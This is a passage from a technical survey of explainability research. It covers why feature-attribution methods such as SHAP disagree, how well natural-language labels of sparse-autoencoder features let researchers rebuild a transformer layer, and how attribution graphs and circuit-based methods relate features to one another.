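The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, although both sets of scores add up to 3. The marginal scores reflect how the model uses its inputs, and the model gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. The conditional scores reflect how well each feature predicts the output, directly or through the other feature. If the model ignored $x_1$ and computed $2x_2$, conditional SHAP would still give $x_1$ half the credit. If $x_1$ were a person's sex, this score would mislead someone asking whether the model uses sex, but it would be useful to someone asking whether sex predicts the model's decisions.

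### A protocol for disagreements

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for deciding whether a disagreement is substantive:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and references.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a much larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

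Comparing marginal with conditional SHAP fails at step 2 because they have different value functions, and most of Krishna and colleagues' comparisons would fail there too. Approximation error is a less likely explanation for their results, because they either increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used well over the recommended number. For COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the features.

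Step 2 doesn't mention the path, although Sarpong and Commey write elsewhere that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same path. Without a shared path, two exact methods can disagree even when they use the same output, features and reference. For $f = x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3, because the methods divide the joint effect by different rules. Requiring those rules to match as well leaves little reason for exact methods to disagree, so any disagreement that remains after the whole protocol probably indicates a bug or an unstable method.

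### Finding regions where methods agree

Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as differences in how methods remove features and how much of each interaction they count, both of which the protocol sets aside. Their method, GRANITE, searches for regions of the input space where these choices don't matter.

The methods can be compared by how they treat interactions between features. A feature's pure effect is the change in output when you add it to an empty input, and its full effect is the change when you remove it from the complete input. In the previous section's AND filter, "free" has a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 1. In the OR filter, it has a pure effect of 1 and a full effect of 0. If features don't interact and are removed in the same way for both measurements, the two effects are equal.

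GRANITE grows a decision tree to bring the pure and full effects closer together. At each step it tries splitting the data on each feature in turn and recomputes both effects in each part, using only that part of the data as the reference. It keeps the split that leaves the least total disagreement. After growing the tree, it removes splits that reduced the disagreement too little. Suppose a model outputs $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is equally often +1 and −1. Over the whole dataset, the pure effect of $x_1$ is zero because the two cases cancel out. After a split on $x_2$, the pure and full effects are both $3x_1$ where $x_2$ is +1 and $-3x_1$ where it is −1. The same procedure can bring marginal and conditional explanations together.

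Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike rentals. For one model of this data, GRANITE separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. With three levels of splits, which give at most eight regions, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained on test data across three kinds of model and four pairs of explanation methods.

If the features are independent and the pure and full effects are equal throughout a region, this agreement shows that the model has no interactions there, so additive scores are exact. But effects that change smoothly may need many regions, and the experiments covered only tabular data.

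Splitting the data into regions also changes what the scores explain, because they now measure the difference from the region's average output instead of the overall average. In the example with $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, splitting on $x_1$ makes marginal and conditional SHAP agree, because $x_1$ no longer varies within a region. But the average output where $x_1 = 1$ is 3, the same as the output being explained, so both methods give both features a score of 0. To find out why the output is 3 above the overall average, you have to look at how GRANITE defined the region.

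### Combining rankings

Another approach is to merge the explanations into one. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor normally produces a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same, so they first convert the rule into importance scores. They then rate each method's ranking on three criteria:

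- simplicity;
- faithfulness, which they measure by whether replacing a highly ranked feature changes the output more;
- stability when they add noise to the data used to fit the explainer.

A decision-making algorithm turns the ratings into a weight for each method. Each feature then gets $1/\text{rank}^2$ points from each method, multiplied by that method's weight, and the totals give the final ranking.

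Chatterjee and colleagues tried this on random forests trained on five credit and health datasets, explaining five to ten cases from each. They mainly wanted to avoid the worst result on any criterion. With their preferred weighting algorithm, the combined ranking was best or tied for best on faithfulness for two datasets, but tied for worst on another. SHAP alone was the most stable method on all five.

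The combined ranking discards the signs and sizes of the scores, as well as the distinction between what each method measures. In the earlier example, marginal SHAP ranks $x_2$ first and conditional SHAP ranks $x_1$ first. Their combined ranking would depend on how the methods were weighted, and a reader couldn't tell whether it described the model's use of the features or the information they carry.

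### Keeping only the orderings that all good models share

Disagreement can also come from the choice of model. Often many models fit the same data about equally well, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose reporting only what is true of every model whose error is below a chosen limit.

They illustrate the idea with five small neural networks trained on artificial data. In the true function, two of the four features had symmetric roles, a third had a smaller effect at the chosen input, and the fourth had no effect. Both symmetric features had the same value at that input, so they should have ranked equally. But averaging the networks gave the two features SHAP scores of 4.65 and 3.90, because four of the five networks ranked the same one higher. The fifth network ranked them the other way and had the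 second-lowest error.

Laberge and colleagues therefore leave that pair unordered. They keep the statement that both features matter more than the third, which holds for all five networks. They drop the irrelevant feature because its sign differed between networks. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

The full method covers every model within the error limit, not just a handful of trained ones. To check whether feature $i$ always matters less than feature $j$, it finds the largest value of $|\phi_i| - |\phi_j|$ that any such model can produce, where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. The ordering holds if this maximum is zero or less. Laberge and colleagues can compute the maximum exactly for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks.

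They applied it to additive models of house prices. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, low quality and a small first floor were among the most important reasons for the low prediction in all the models. In one model, the lack of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price, but its score had the opposite sign in other models within the limit, so the partial order omits it.

A looser error limit admits more models and leaves fewer statements that hold for all of them. Laberge and colleagues chose a limit near the point where the number of shared statements began to level off. That choice is reasonable, but it is a judgement.

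Even when all the models agree, they can be wrong. One house sold for $466,000, but the models' predictions ranged from $350,000 to $415,000, so all of them were too low. And if a bank uses one model, a customer may need to know what that model did, even if other good models would have done something else.

### Models that make the same predictions

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tested whether models that agree on a prediction also get the same explanation. The experiment used 24 datasets and five kinds of model, four built from decision trees and one linear (logistic regression). For each dataset, Thackshanaramana compared the models' SHAP scores on the test cases that all five models put in the same class, which averaged 68.3% of test cases.

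In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants rated high-risk by both XGBoost (a tree model) and logistic regression, the top-ranked feature was typically prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana's explanation is that a linear model can't represent interactions. Its score for one feature never depends on another feature's value, while a tree model's score can depend on it. This is plausible, but the experiment probably overstates how much the type of model matters. The tree models' scores came from a version of SHAP made for trees, and logistic regression's came from KernelSHAP, so the explainer changed along with the model. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five datasets, the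 gap between the two averages was 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the main experiment.

In a further test, XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana treats this as the central result, but the reruns were probably identical models because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling. Neural networks are a better test of retraining, and pairs of them had an average correlation of only 0.55, with 34.4% of comparisons below 0.5.

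Two models that make "the same predictions" can put someone in the same class with probabilities of 51% and 99%, and can behave differently on other inputs. If two models compute the same function, their exact SHAP scores must be the same when the output being explained and the reference are also the same.

### Is disagreement a fault?

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explainers agree more, and letting developers adjust how much they agree. This has practical appeal because someone who has been refused a loan needs a usable answer rather than conflicting lists of reasons. The agreement reflects a real change in how the model works if training makes it closer to additive, but if training only makes the explainers' outputs match, the user loses a warning that the model is hard to summarise.

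For the spam filters, the disagreement between the methods is the most useful part of the explanation. The full effect of "free" minus its pure effect is +1 for the AND filter and −1 for the OR filter. This difference is the interaction, which the filters' identical Shapley values do not show.

Thackshanaramana argues against seeing different models' explanations as complementary views of the same data, based on a reliability score: the average correlation between the models' attributions for one case. When the score was above 0.7, an additional model agreed with the others 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana reasons that complementary views would differ more evenly across cases. But interactions matter more for some inputs than for others, so you would also expect uneven disagreement if the differences were informative. The score may still be useful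 as a warning, but it predicts agreement between models, not whether an explanation is true, and its thresholds come from the same datasets used to test it.

The choice between these readings matters for fairness audits. Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost and logistic regression on 200 people in a census dataset for whom both models predicted the same income class. The models' top three features differed for 99.5% of these people. Logistic regression's top three usually included sex, while XGBoost's were usually marital status, relationship and occupation. XGBoost could be getting much of the same information from the relationship column, which includes the values "husband" and "wife", but an auditor who saw only its list might conclude that sex played little part.

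## Rebuilding part of a language model from the labels of its features

Comparing explanations shows whether they agree, but not whether they are enough to reproduce what a network does. For internal features, researchers can test this by removing the part of the network that computes the features, predicting the features' activity from their labels, and checking whether the network still works. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. When they predicted every feature's activity from its label, the layer was about as useful as if it had output nothing.

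### How a feature gets its label and its score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had built the pipeline that wrote the labels. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the active tokens and their strengths.
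3. Ask another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of the pattern in these passages.

The label depends on which passages Llama is given. Llama wrote a label about buffers when given one feature's strongest examples, which left out the feature's weaker responses to words like "buff" and "Buffy". Examples from the feature's whole range led to a broader label that included those responses and scored higher. For a feature about food, however, the strongest examples led to the better label, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles.

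To score a label, a language model reads the label and predicts where the feature is active in new text. In simulation scoring, the model predicts the feature's strength at each token. In detection scoring, it picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in fuzzing it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. The median detection score was about 0.75, compared with 0.51 for random labels.

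The same label can score differently on fuzzing and detection. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, partly because many passages contain such verbs without activating the feature.

### Replacing the layer

Each layer of Pythia contains a feedforward network, also called an MLP, which transforms the activation of each token separately. Its neurons are hard to label one by one, so Paulo and Belrose first trained a more interpretable replacement for the MLP in the sixth layer. The replacement, called a transcoder, has almost the same structure as a sparse autoencoder. But a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

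$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The encoder, $W_1x + b_1$, computes a strength for each of 32,768 features. TopK keeps the 32 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, $W_2$, has one output vector per feature. It multiplies each active feature's vector by the feature's strength and adds the results. The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ maps the input directly to the output, bypassing the features. It makes the transcoder more accurate, but no label describes what it contributes.

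Paulo and Belrose then replaced the encoder with a language model, the simulator. For the last token of a passage, the procedure is:

1. Give the simulator, Llama 3 8B, the passage and one feature's label, and ask how strongly the token fits the label on a scale from 0 to 9. The prediction is the average of the ten possible answers, weighted by the probability Llama gives to each.
2. Repeat this for all 32,768 features.
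3. Rescale the predictions using quantile normalization.
4. Keep the 32 largest predictions and set the others to zero.
5. Use the transcoder's decoder to turn these into an output for the layer, and patch it into Pythia, which means inserting it in place of the real output. Pythia then finishes its computation and predicts the next token.

For 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions.

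Quantile normalization is necessary because the simulator greatly overestimated how often features were active. For each feature, it replaces a prediction $p$ with

$$\tilde{p} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{pred}}(p)\bigr)$$

Here $F_{\text{pred}}(p)$ is the share of the feature's predictions that are no higher than $p$, and $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}$ gives the strength at the same rank among the feature's true activations. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only the top thousandth of its predictions stay above zero. The order of the predictions doesn't change, so normalization can't help if the simulator gives its highest ratings to the wrong passages. Normalization also adds information missing from the label, namely how often and how strongly the feature is active.

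### What happened to the model's predictions

Paulo and Belrose measured the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token. Unmodified Pythia had a loss of 3.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% for that token. To make increases in the loss easier to interpret, they compared them with the losses of versions of Pythia saved partway through training.

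| Sixth-layer MLP | Share of training data at which Pythia had a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its own encoder | 25% |
| Transcoder with all features predicted from labels | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | about the same as with labels |
| Labels without quantile normalization | close to none |

These percentages are rough because the loss on these passages didn't fall steadily during training. They also don't mean that this layer accounts for most of Pythia's performance. The rest of the model still runs when this layer's output is set to zero, so the labels could only have recovered the difference between zeroing the layer and using the transcoder, and they recovered almost none of it. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results.

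Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the features and kept the true activity of the others. Replacing the features with the best detection scores did slightly better than zeroing, while replacing randomly chosen features did worse. The scores are therefore of some use in identifying usable labels. But part of the advantage could come from the features themselves, because replacing a rarely active feature does little harm even if its label is bad.

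Selecting only a few top-scoring features is less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored labels for two models, including Pythia 160M, using different random samples of activating examples. On three of their four metrics, including detection, the top 10 or 20 features from one sample overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance. Paulo and Belrose chose much larger groups, where noise in individual scores matters less.

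Across the whole layer, the rewritten model has so far beaten zeroing only when the procedure normalized its predictions to each feature's true distribution of activity on the test passages, instead of a distribution from a larger body of text. Sample size probably explains much of the difference between the two results. A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens is active in only about ten of 10,000 passages, so the two distributions can differ a lot by chance. Paulo and Belrose expect that 100,000 passages would bring a similar improvement without using the true distribution, but that would have taken over three billion predictions.

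### Why good scores don't add up

A label can do well on 200 test passages and still be nearly useless for rebuilding a layer, because half of the test passages activate the feature, while only 32 of the 32,768 features (about 0.1%) are active on any one token.

Let sensitivity be the share of active cases that the simulator finds, and specificity the share of inactive cases that it correctly leaves inactive. If a share $\pi$ of all cases are active, the share of predicted activations that are real is

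$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

$\pi$ is 0.5 in the scoring test and about 0.001 in the layer. The table's figures are for a simulator that finds every active feature, which is a generous assumption.

| Specificity | Accuracy on 100 active and 100 inactive passages | False activations per token | True activations per token | Precision in the layer |
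|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 6,547 | 32 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 327 | 32 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 33 | 32 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 99.995% | 3 | 32 | 91% |

At 99% specificity, there are ten false activations for every true one. Paulo and Belrose found an average specificity of only about 80%, which gives roughly 6,500 false activations.

Step 4 keeps only 32 features, so false activations displace true ones. If you picked 32 features at random from those the simulator flagged, about three would be truly active at 99% specificity, and usually none at 80%. Picking by the simulator's ratings works better than picking at random, and normalization removes many false activations. But normalization also removes some true ones, so it raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.

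The scoring test is too small to show whether a label is precise enough. A label with 99% specificity has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 inactive passages. You would need about 3,000 inactive passages with no mistakes to be 95% confident that specificity is at least 99.9%. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, instead of accuracy because features are inactive much more often than active. However, F1 doesn't solve the problem if half the test passages are active.

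Randomly chosen inactive passages are also too easy, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature responds to a word only in a certain context, a random passage probably won't contain the word, so the test can't reveal that the label left out the context. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label will probably mention only "Tom".

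### Incoherent or only imprecise?

The labels clearly fail the sufficiency test, but they don't necessarily contradict one another. No pair of scores could fit the "not great" example, because its words interacted. The transcoder's features can't interact this way once the encoder has computed their strengths, because the decoder only adds up their contributions. If every feature's strength were predicted correctly from its label on every token, the rebuilt layer would match the transcoder exactly. The failure must therefore come from errors about individual features, and the arithmetic shows that modest errors are enough to cause it.

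The errors may still be related. If many features have overlapping labels, one passage could falsely activate a group of them. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked at 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The annotators' notes often gave finer distinctions, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", that the labels left out.

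McCann's figures overstate the problem for rebuilding a single layer, because the features came from two models and many places within them. The 101 "plural nouns" features were spread over 18 places, fewer than six in each on average. But ten features in a single place had the label "she". A simulator given only that label must give all ten the same rating on every passage, even if they respond to different passages. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found a similar problem with five coffee features from one sparse autoencoder. It tested them on groups of words chosen to fit each feature's description, but couldn't tell them apart.

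A simple control could distinguish scattered errors from related ones. It would add random errors to the true feature activity, giving each feature the same rates of false activations and misses as its label produces, and patch the result into the model. If this does as much damage as the labels did, random errors at those rates are enough to explain the failure. If the labels do more damage, their errors must occur together in harmful combinations. If they do less, the simulator may be replacing the right features with wrong ones that have similar effects. Paulo and Belrose didn't run this control.

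McCann proposes a more direct test of overlapping labels, called discrimination scoring, but hasn't run it either. The test pairs each feature with others that are active on similar text. For each pair, a judge sees the first feature's label and two passages, one that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and has to say which passage fits the label better. If "plural nouns" describes both features equally well, the judge will be right only half the time, even if the label scores well on ordinary detection.

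A low discrimination score could come from a fault in the labelling or in the sparse autoencoder, and Kim and colleagues, who found the "sta" and "state" features, distinguish the two. If a label misses a topic or spelling pattern that the examples share, the labelling is at fault, and a better prompt might fix it. When two features divide one concept arbitrarily, or a feature responds to examples with nothing in common, the sparse autoencoder is at fault, and Kim and colleagues suggest retraining it. You could still write a precise label for the "sta" feature by listing "state" as an exception. With enough such exceptions, the labels might rebuild the layer, but they would be much harder to understand.

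### Attempts to write sharper labels

Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the labelling model pairs of very similar features, so that it has to describe the difference. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi use a related method in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025). They look for sentences that don't activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do, which makes it easier to show that a label is too broad. They also split labels into components and revise them repeatedly.

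Other methods use the feature's responses as feedback. *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations for each feature, tests them and refines them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses this feedback to train its labelling model. In one example, the existing label was about web development instructions, and text written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. The new label narrowed this to the programming language Dart, and text written to fit it activated the feature strongly.

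*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a neuron several labels if it responds to several different things, then revises each label using the neuron's activity. Across three models, the revisions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activity by about 0.05 to 0.10. The highest resulting correlation was 0.66.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels a new feature without example passages, by inserting the feature's decoder vector into a language model trained to describe such vectors. In the strictest test on features from the whole dictionary, the best version agreed with existing labels 56% of the time. The vector therefore contains much of the information in those labels, but they came from example passages, so agreeing with them doesn't make a label more precise. Another way to narrow down a label is to read it together with the feature's connections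 to other features.

Some labels may already be precise enough. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* describes an informal check in which language models turned the labels of some features into text-search patterns. About half of the labels had nearly perfect F1 scores, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Features that fit a search pattern are probably among the easiest to describe, so the share of precise labels could be lower for features that respond to topics or tone.

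A narrower label should reduce false activations. But the gains in correlation and agreement are for one feature at a time, so they don't show how much of a layer could be rebuilt from the new labels.

### Joint tests on larger models

A companion experiment, *generating text using nl to simulate activations*, came from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work. It used Gemma 2 9B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M. The sparse autoencoder for Gemma had about 131,000 features, with around 50 of them active on each token. In preliminary tests, replacing the whole encoder with a simulator almost completely destroyed the model's performance, so the main experiment studied parts of the task separately.

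The simulator identified about 42% of the active features and correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones. Across the full dictionary, it would correctly mark about 20 features as active and wrongly mark about 13,000 others. When EleutherAI raised the threshold so that the simulator marked only about 50 features as active, usually all of them were inactive.

The choice of metric made a large difference here too. The test included all the active features but only 1,000 inactive ones. AUC, the chance that a random active feature gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, was a respectable 0.82, while F1 was only 0.24. Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUC failed simple checks of whether a metric penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow, while F1 passed them.

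The simulator had trouble predicting the strength of active features as well as finding them. Even when a feature was known to be active, the predicted strengths had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. Keeping the strongest 20% of active features preserved much of the model's behaviour, so missing weak features did little harm, but missing a strong one could change the output completely.

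The simulator may account for part of the failure. Llama 3.1 70B found 44% of the active features, hardly more than the 8B version. Giving the 8B version each label's score raised its share to about 58%. Newer language models might do better still, but no simulator can reliably apply a condition that the label leaves out.

Replacing several parts of a model at once has worked better with programs than with labels. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs to imitate attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on other tokens. They tested the programs in models of up to 3 billion parameters, replacing the best-imitated heads first. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16% on average.

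In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing heads with programs did less damage than zeroing the same heads at every level of replacement tested. In TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, perhaps because the first heads replaced contributed little. Programs written for a different type of head did far more damage than zeroing, so the damage depended on what a program computed.

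This was easier than rebuilding a layer from labels. Hayes and colleagues replaced only the attention pattern, left the rest of each head's computation intact, and measured perplexity on simple children's stories. They could also leave out the heads that their programs imitated badly. A program also gives an exact output for every passage, so no simulator is needed to interpret the program.

Natural language autoencoders instead describe a whole activation in one text, which avoids having to predict thousands of features. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* is an early attempt to extend this to a model's whole computation. Its rebuilt version of a 0.5-billion-parameter model matched the original's top choice of next token 29.5% of the time.

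## Labels read alone and labels read with a feature's connections

The labels in Paulo and Belrose's rewriting experiment came only from passages that activate a feature. But a feature is also connected to the tokens and earlier features that raise or lower its activity, and to the later features and model output that it affects. A label can fit every example passage and still conflict with these connections.

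Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. From example passages, the researchers first thought the feature stood for sums ending in 5. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken "sums ending in 5" label fits 37 + 58. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check, because the researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

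They also give an argument that rules out labels of this kind. Suppose a feature reads the two final digits directly. Its input is then $p(x) + q(y)$, with one part from each digit, and the feature is active if this input is above a threshold. For any such feature,

$$[p(6) + q(9)] + [p(7) + q(8)] = [p(6) + q(8)] + [p(7) + q(9)]$$

If the feature responds to 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, both brackets on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would also respond to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, and neither sum ends in 5. A model needs an intermediate step to recognise sums ending in 5, and features like "6 + 9" provide it.

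### Tracing effects through one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, a map of how features affect each other and the output on a single prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLPs. It works like the transcoder in the Pythia experiment, except that each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

For a given prompt, they keep the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values the model actually used. They also add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

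$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that strength adds to the input of feature $t$, summed over all the direct routes between them. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. The same calculation gives the effects on the output.

These sums are exact for the rebuilt model, but the original model may respond differently when a feature changes. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change but much less accurate many layers later.

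The graphs are also too large to read in full. Removing the less important parts typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and capitalizations, but all three promote the same later features, and only the word's initial D matters for this prompt.

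The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They suppressed whole groups to test their effects, but didn't measure whether the groups were coherent. A group's label may also not describe what any of its members does in general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but no feature was.

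The error terms are gaps in the explanation. They affect later features, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so a path traced backwards stops there. In one representative graph, 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or tokens, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%. In another case, the spelling and capitals in a request for malware were scrambled, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

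Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

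### Writing labels from connections

In attribution graphs, researchers use connections to interpret features that mostly have labels already. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use connections to write the labels. Their first method, WeightLens, needs neither example passages nor a labelling model:

1. Find the tokens whose embeddings (the vectors that represent them before the first layer) match the feature's encoder vector unusually well.
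2. Find the earlier features whose decoder vectors match it unusually well, and add the tokens from their labels.
3. Run the model on each of these tokens alone, and keep those that activate the feature.

A feature's connections can support a label that seems wrong when the feature is read alone. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "all", but its best-matching tokens include "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. Its strongest connection is to a feature in layer 18 that matches "all", "All" and "ALL".

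Labels from weights and from passages can each miss some of what activates a feature. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, one feature in layer 3 had a label about Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens found that the word "receptor" also activates this feature, and the word was common in the feature's strongest examples. But WeightLens missed the plotting code. It found a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", then discarded those words because they don't activate the layer 3 feature by themselves.

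WeightLens produced usable labels for 59% of the features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. Many of the remaining features depend on context, and for these Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens. For each example passage, it identifies the earlier tokens that contributed to the feature's activity through attention, and which of the model's next words the feature promoted. The labelling model receives only these words. CircuitLens also groups passages by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed, so that a feature with several uses can get a separate description for each.

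Feature 612 in layer 21 of Gemma shows why the grouping helps. In one group of passages, the feature is active on common words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the", which suggest no topic. But the earlier features that contribute to it respond to arms and other body parts, bone and joint disease, and medical procedures on animals. The feature also promotes the names of body parts. After "flexion in", for example, the model writes "knee", even though no body part has appeared yet. In a second group, the contributing features respond to dashes and expressions such as "by-the-book", and in a third, to medical text, abbreviations and "@". A label based only on the strongest examples would probably describe the most common use among them.

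Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored labels on four measures, each with a maximum of 1. Clarity is high if text written to fit the label activates the feature. Responsiveness is high if ordinary text that fits the label activates the feature more than other text does, and purity is high if the feature is active only on text that fits. Faithfulness is high if strengthening or suppressing the feature changes how often the labelled concept appears in the model's output. These are the average scores for layer 21:

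| Measure | Strongest examples alone | Strongest examples with CircuitLens | Both methods, with about 1% as much text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Responsiveness | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Purity | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Connections made the labels much clearer, but purity didn't improve, so the new labels still left out some of what activates the features. Part of the gain in clarity may come from showing the labelling model more examples, since CircuitLens usually sampled 100 passages per feature, compared with 15 for the older method.

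The low faithfulness scores are a bigger problem for claims about what a feature does to the output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think redundancy causes the low scores, because when one feature changes, others still produce the same effect, like the two words in the OR filter. They suggest changing groups of features together, which would better test a label that describes a shared effect.

The number of uses a feature appears to have also depends on a setting in the grouping algorithm. For a feature about colours, one setting put the examples in a single group. A stricter setting separated white clothes from green or black boxes and bags, and left out a grey mouse and a blue frock. The researchers thought the single group was clearer. The final CircuitLens label covered colour adjectives that often describe clothing, plus words for materials. It hardly differed from the existing labels.

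### What interactions cost in a proof

If you understand how a model works, you should be able to prove something about its performance with less computation than it takes to run the model on every example. Such a proof is called a compact proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations at many layers from a single set of feature strengths.

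The proof works through the model layer by layer. Let $u$ be the list of feature strengths for an input, $W^l u$ the crosscoder's rebuilt activation at layer $l$, and $f^l$ the computation that layer performs. If the rebuilt activation at the previous layer is within $\varepsilon^{l-1}$ of the real one, the error at layer $l$ is at most

$$\varepsilon^l = K^l \varepsilon^{l-1} + \bigl\| f^l(W^{l-1}u) - W^l u \bigr\|$$

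$K^l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 1, the bound grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 over four layers. Even modest errors can therefore make the final bound too large to be useful.

To keep the proof short, you can replace the layer's computation with a sum of functions $g_v$, each of which depends on one feature. The interactions between features then appear as an error:

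$$\Bigl\| f^l(W^{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v) \Bigr\|$$

Suppose two features contribute +3 and −2 to a neuron that sets negative totals to zero. The neuron would output 3 for the first feature alone and 0 for the second alone, which add up to 3, but it outputs 1 when both are present. A proof that treats the features separately must allow for this error. Checking every combination of features would remove the error, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially, and the proof would no longer be compact.

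The paper's interaction measure starts from the feature that contributes most to a neuron on a given token. Every other feature gets a score equal to the size of its contribution, scaled by how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output. In the example, the second feature's contribution is 2, and ignoring it causes an error of 2. But the measure would also count 2 if the contributions were +3 and +2, although these simply add up to 5. It is therefore better understood as a measure of the error from keeping only one feature per neuron than as an exact measure of interaction.

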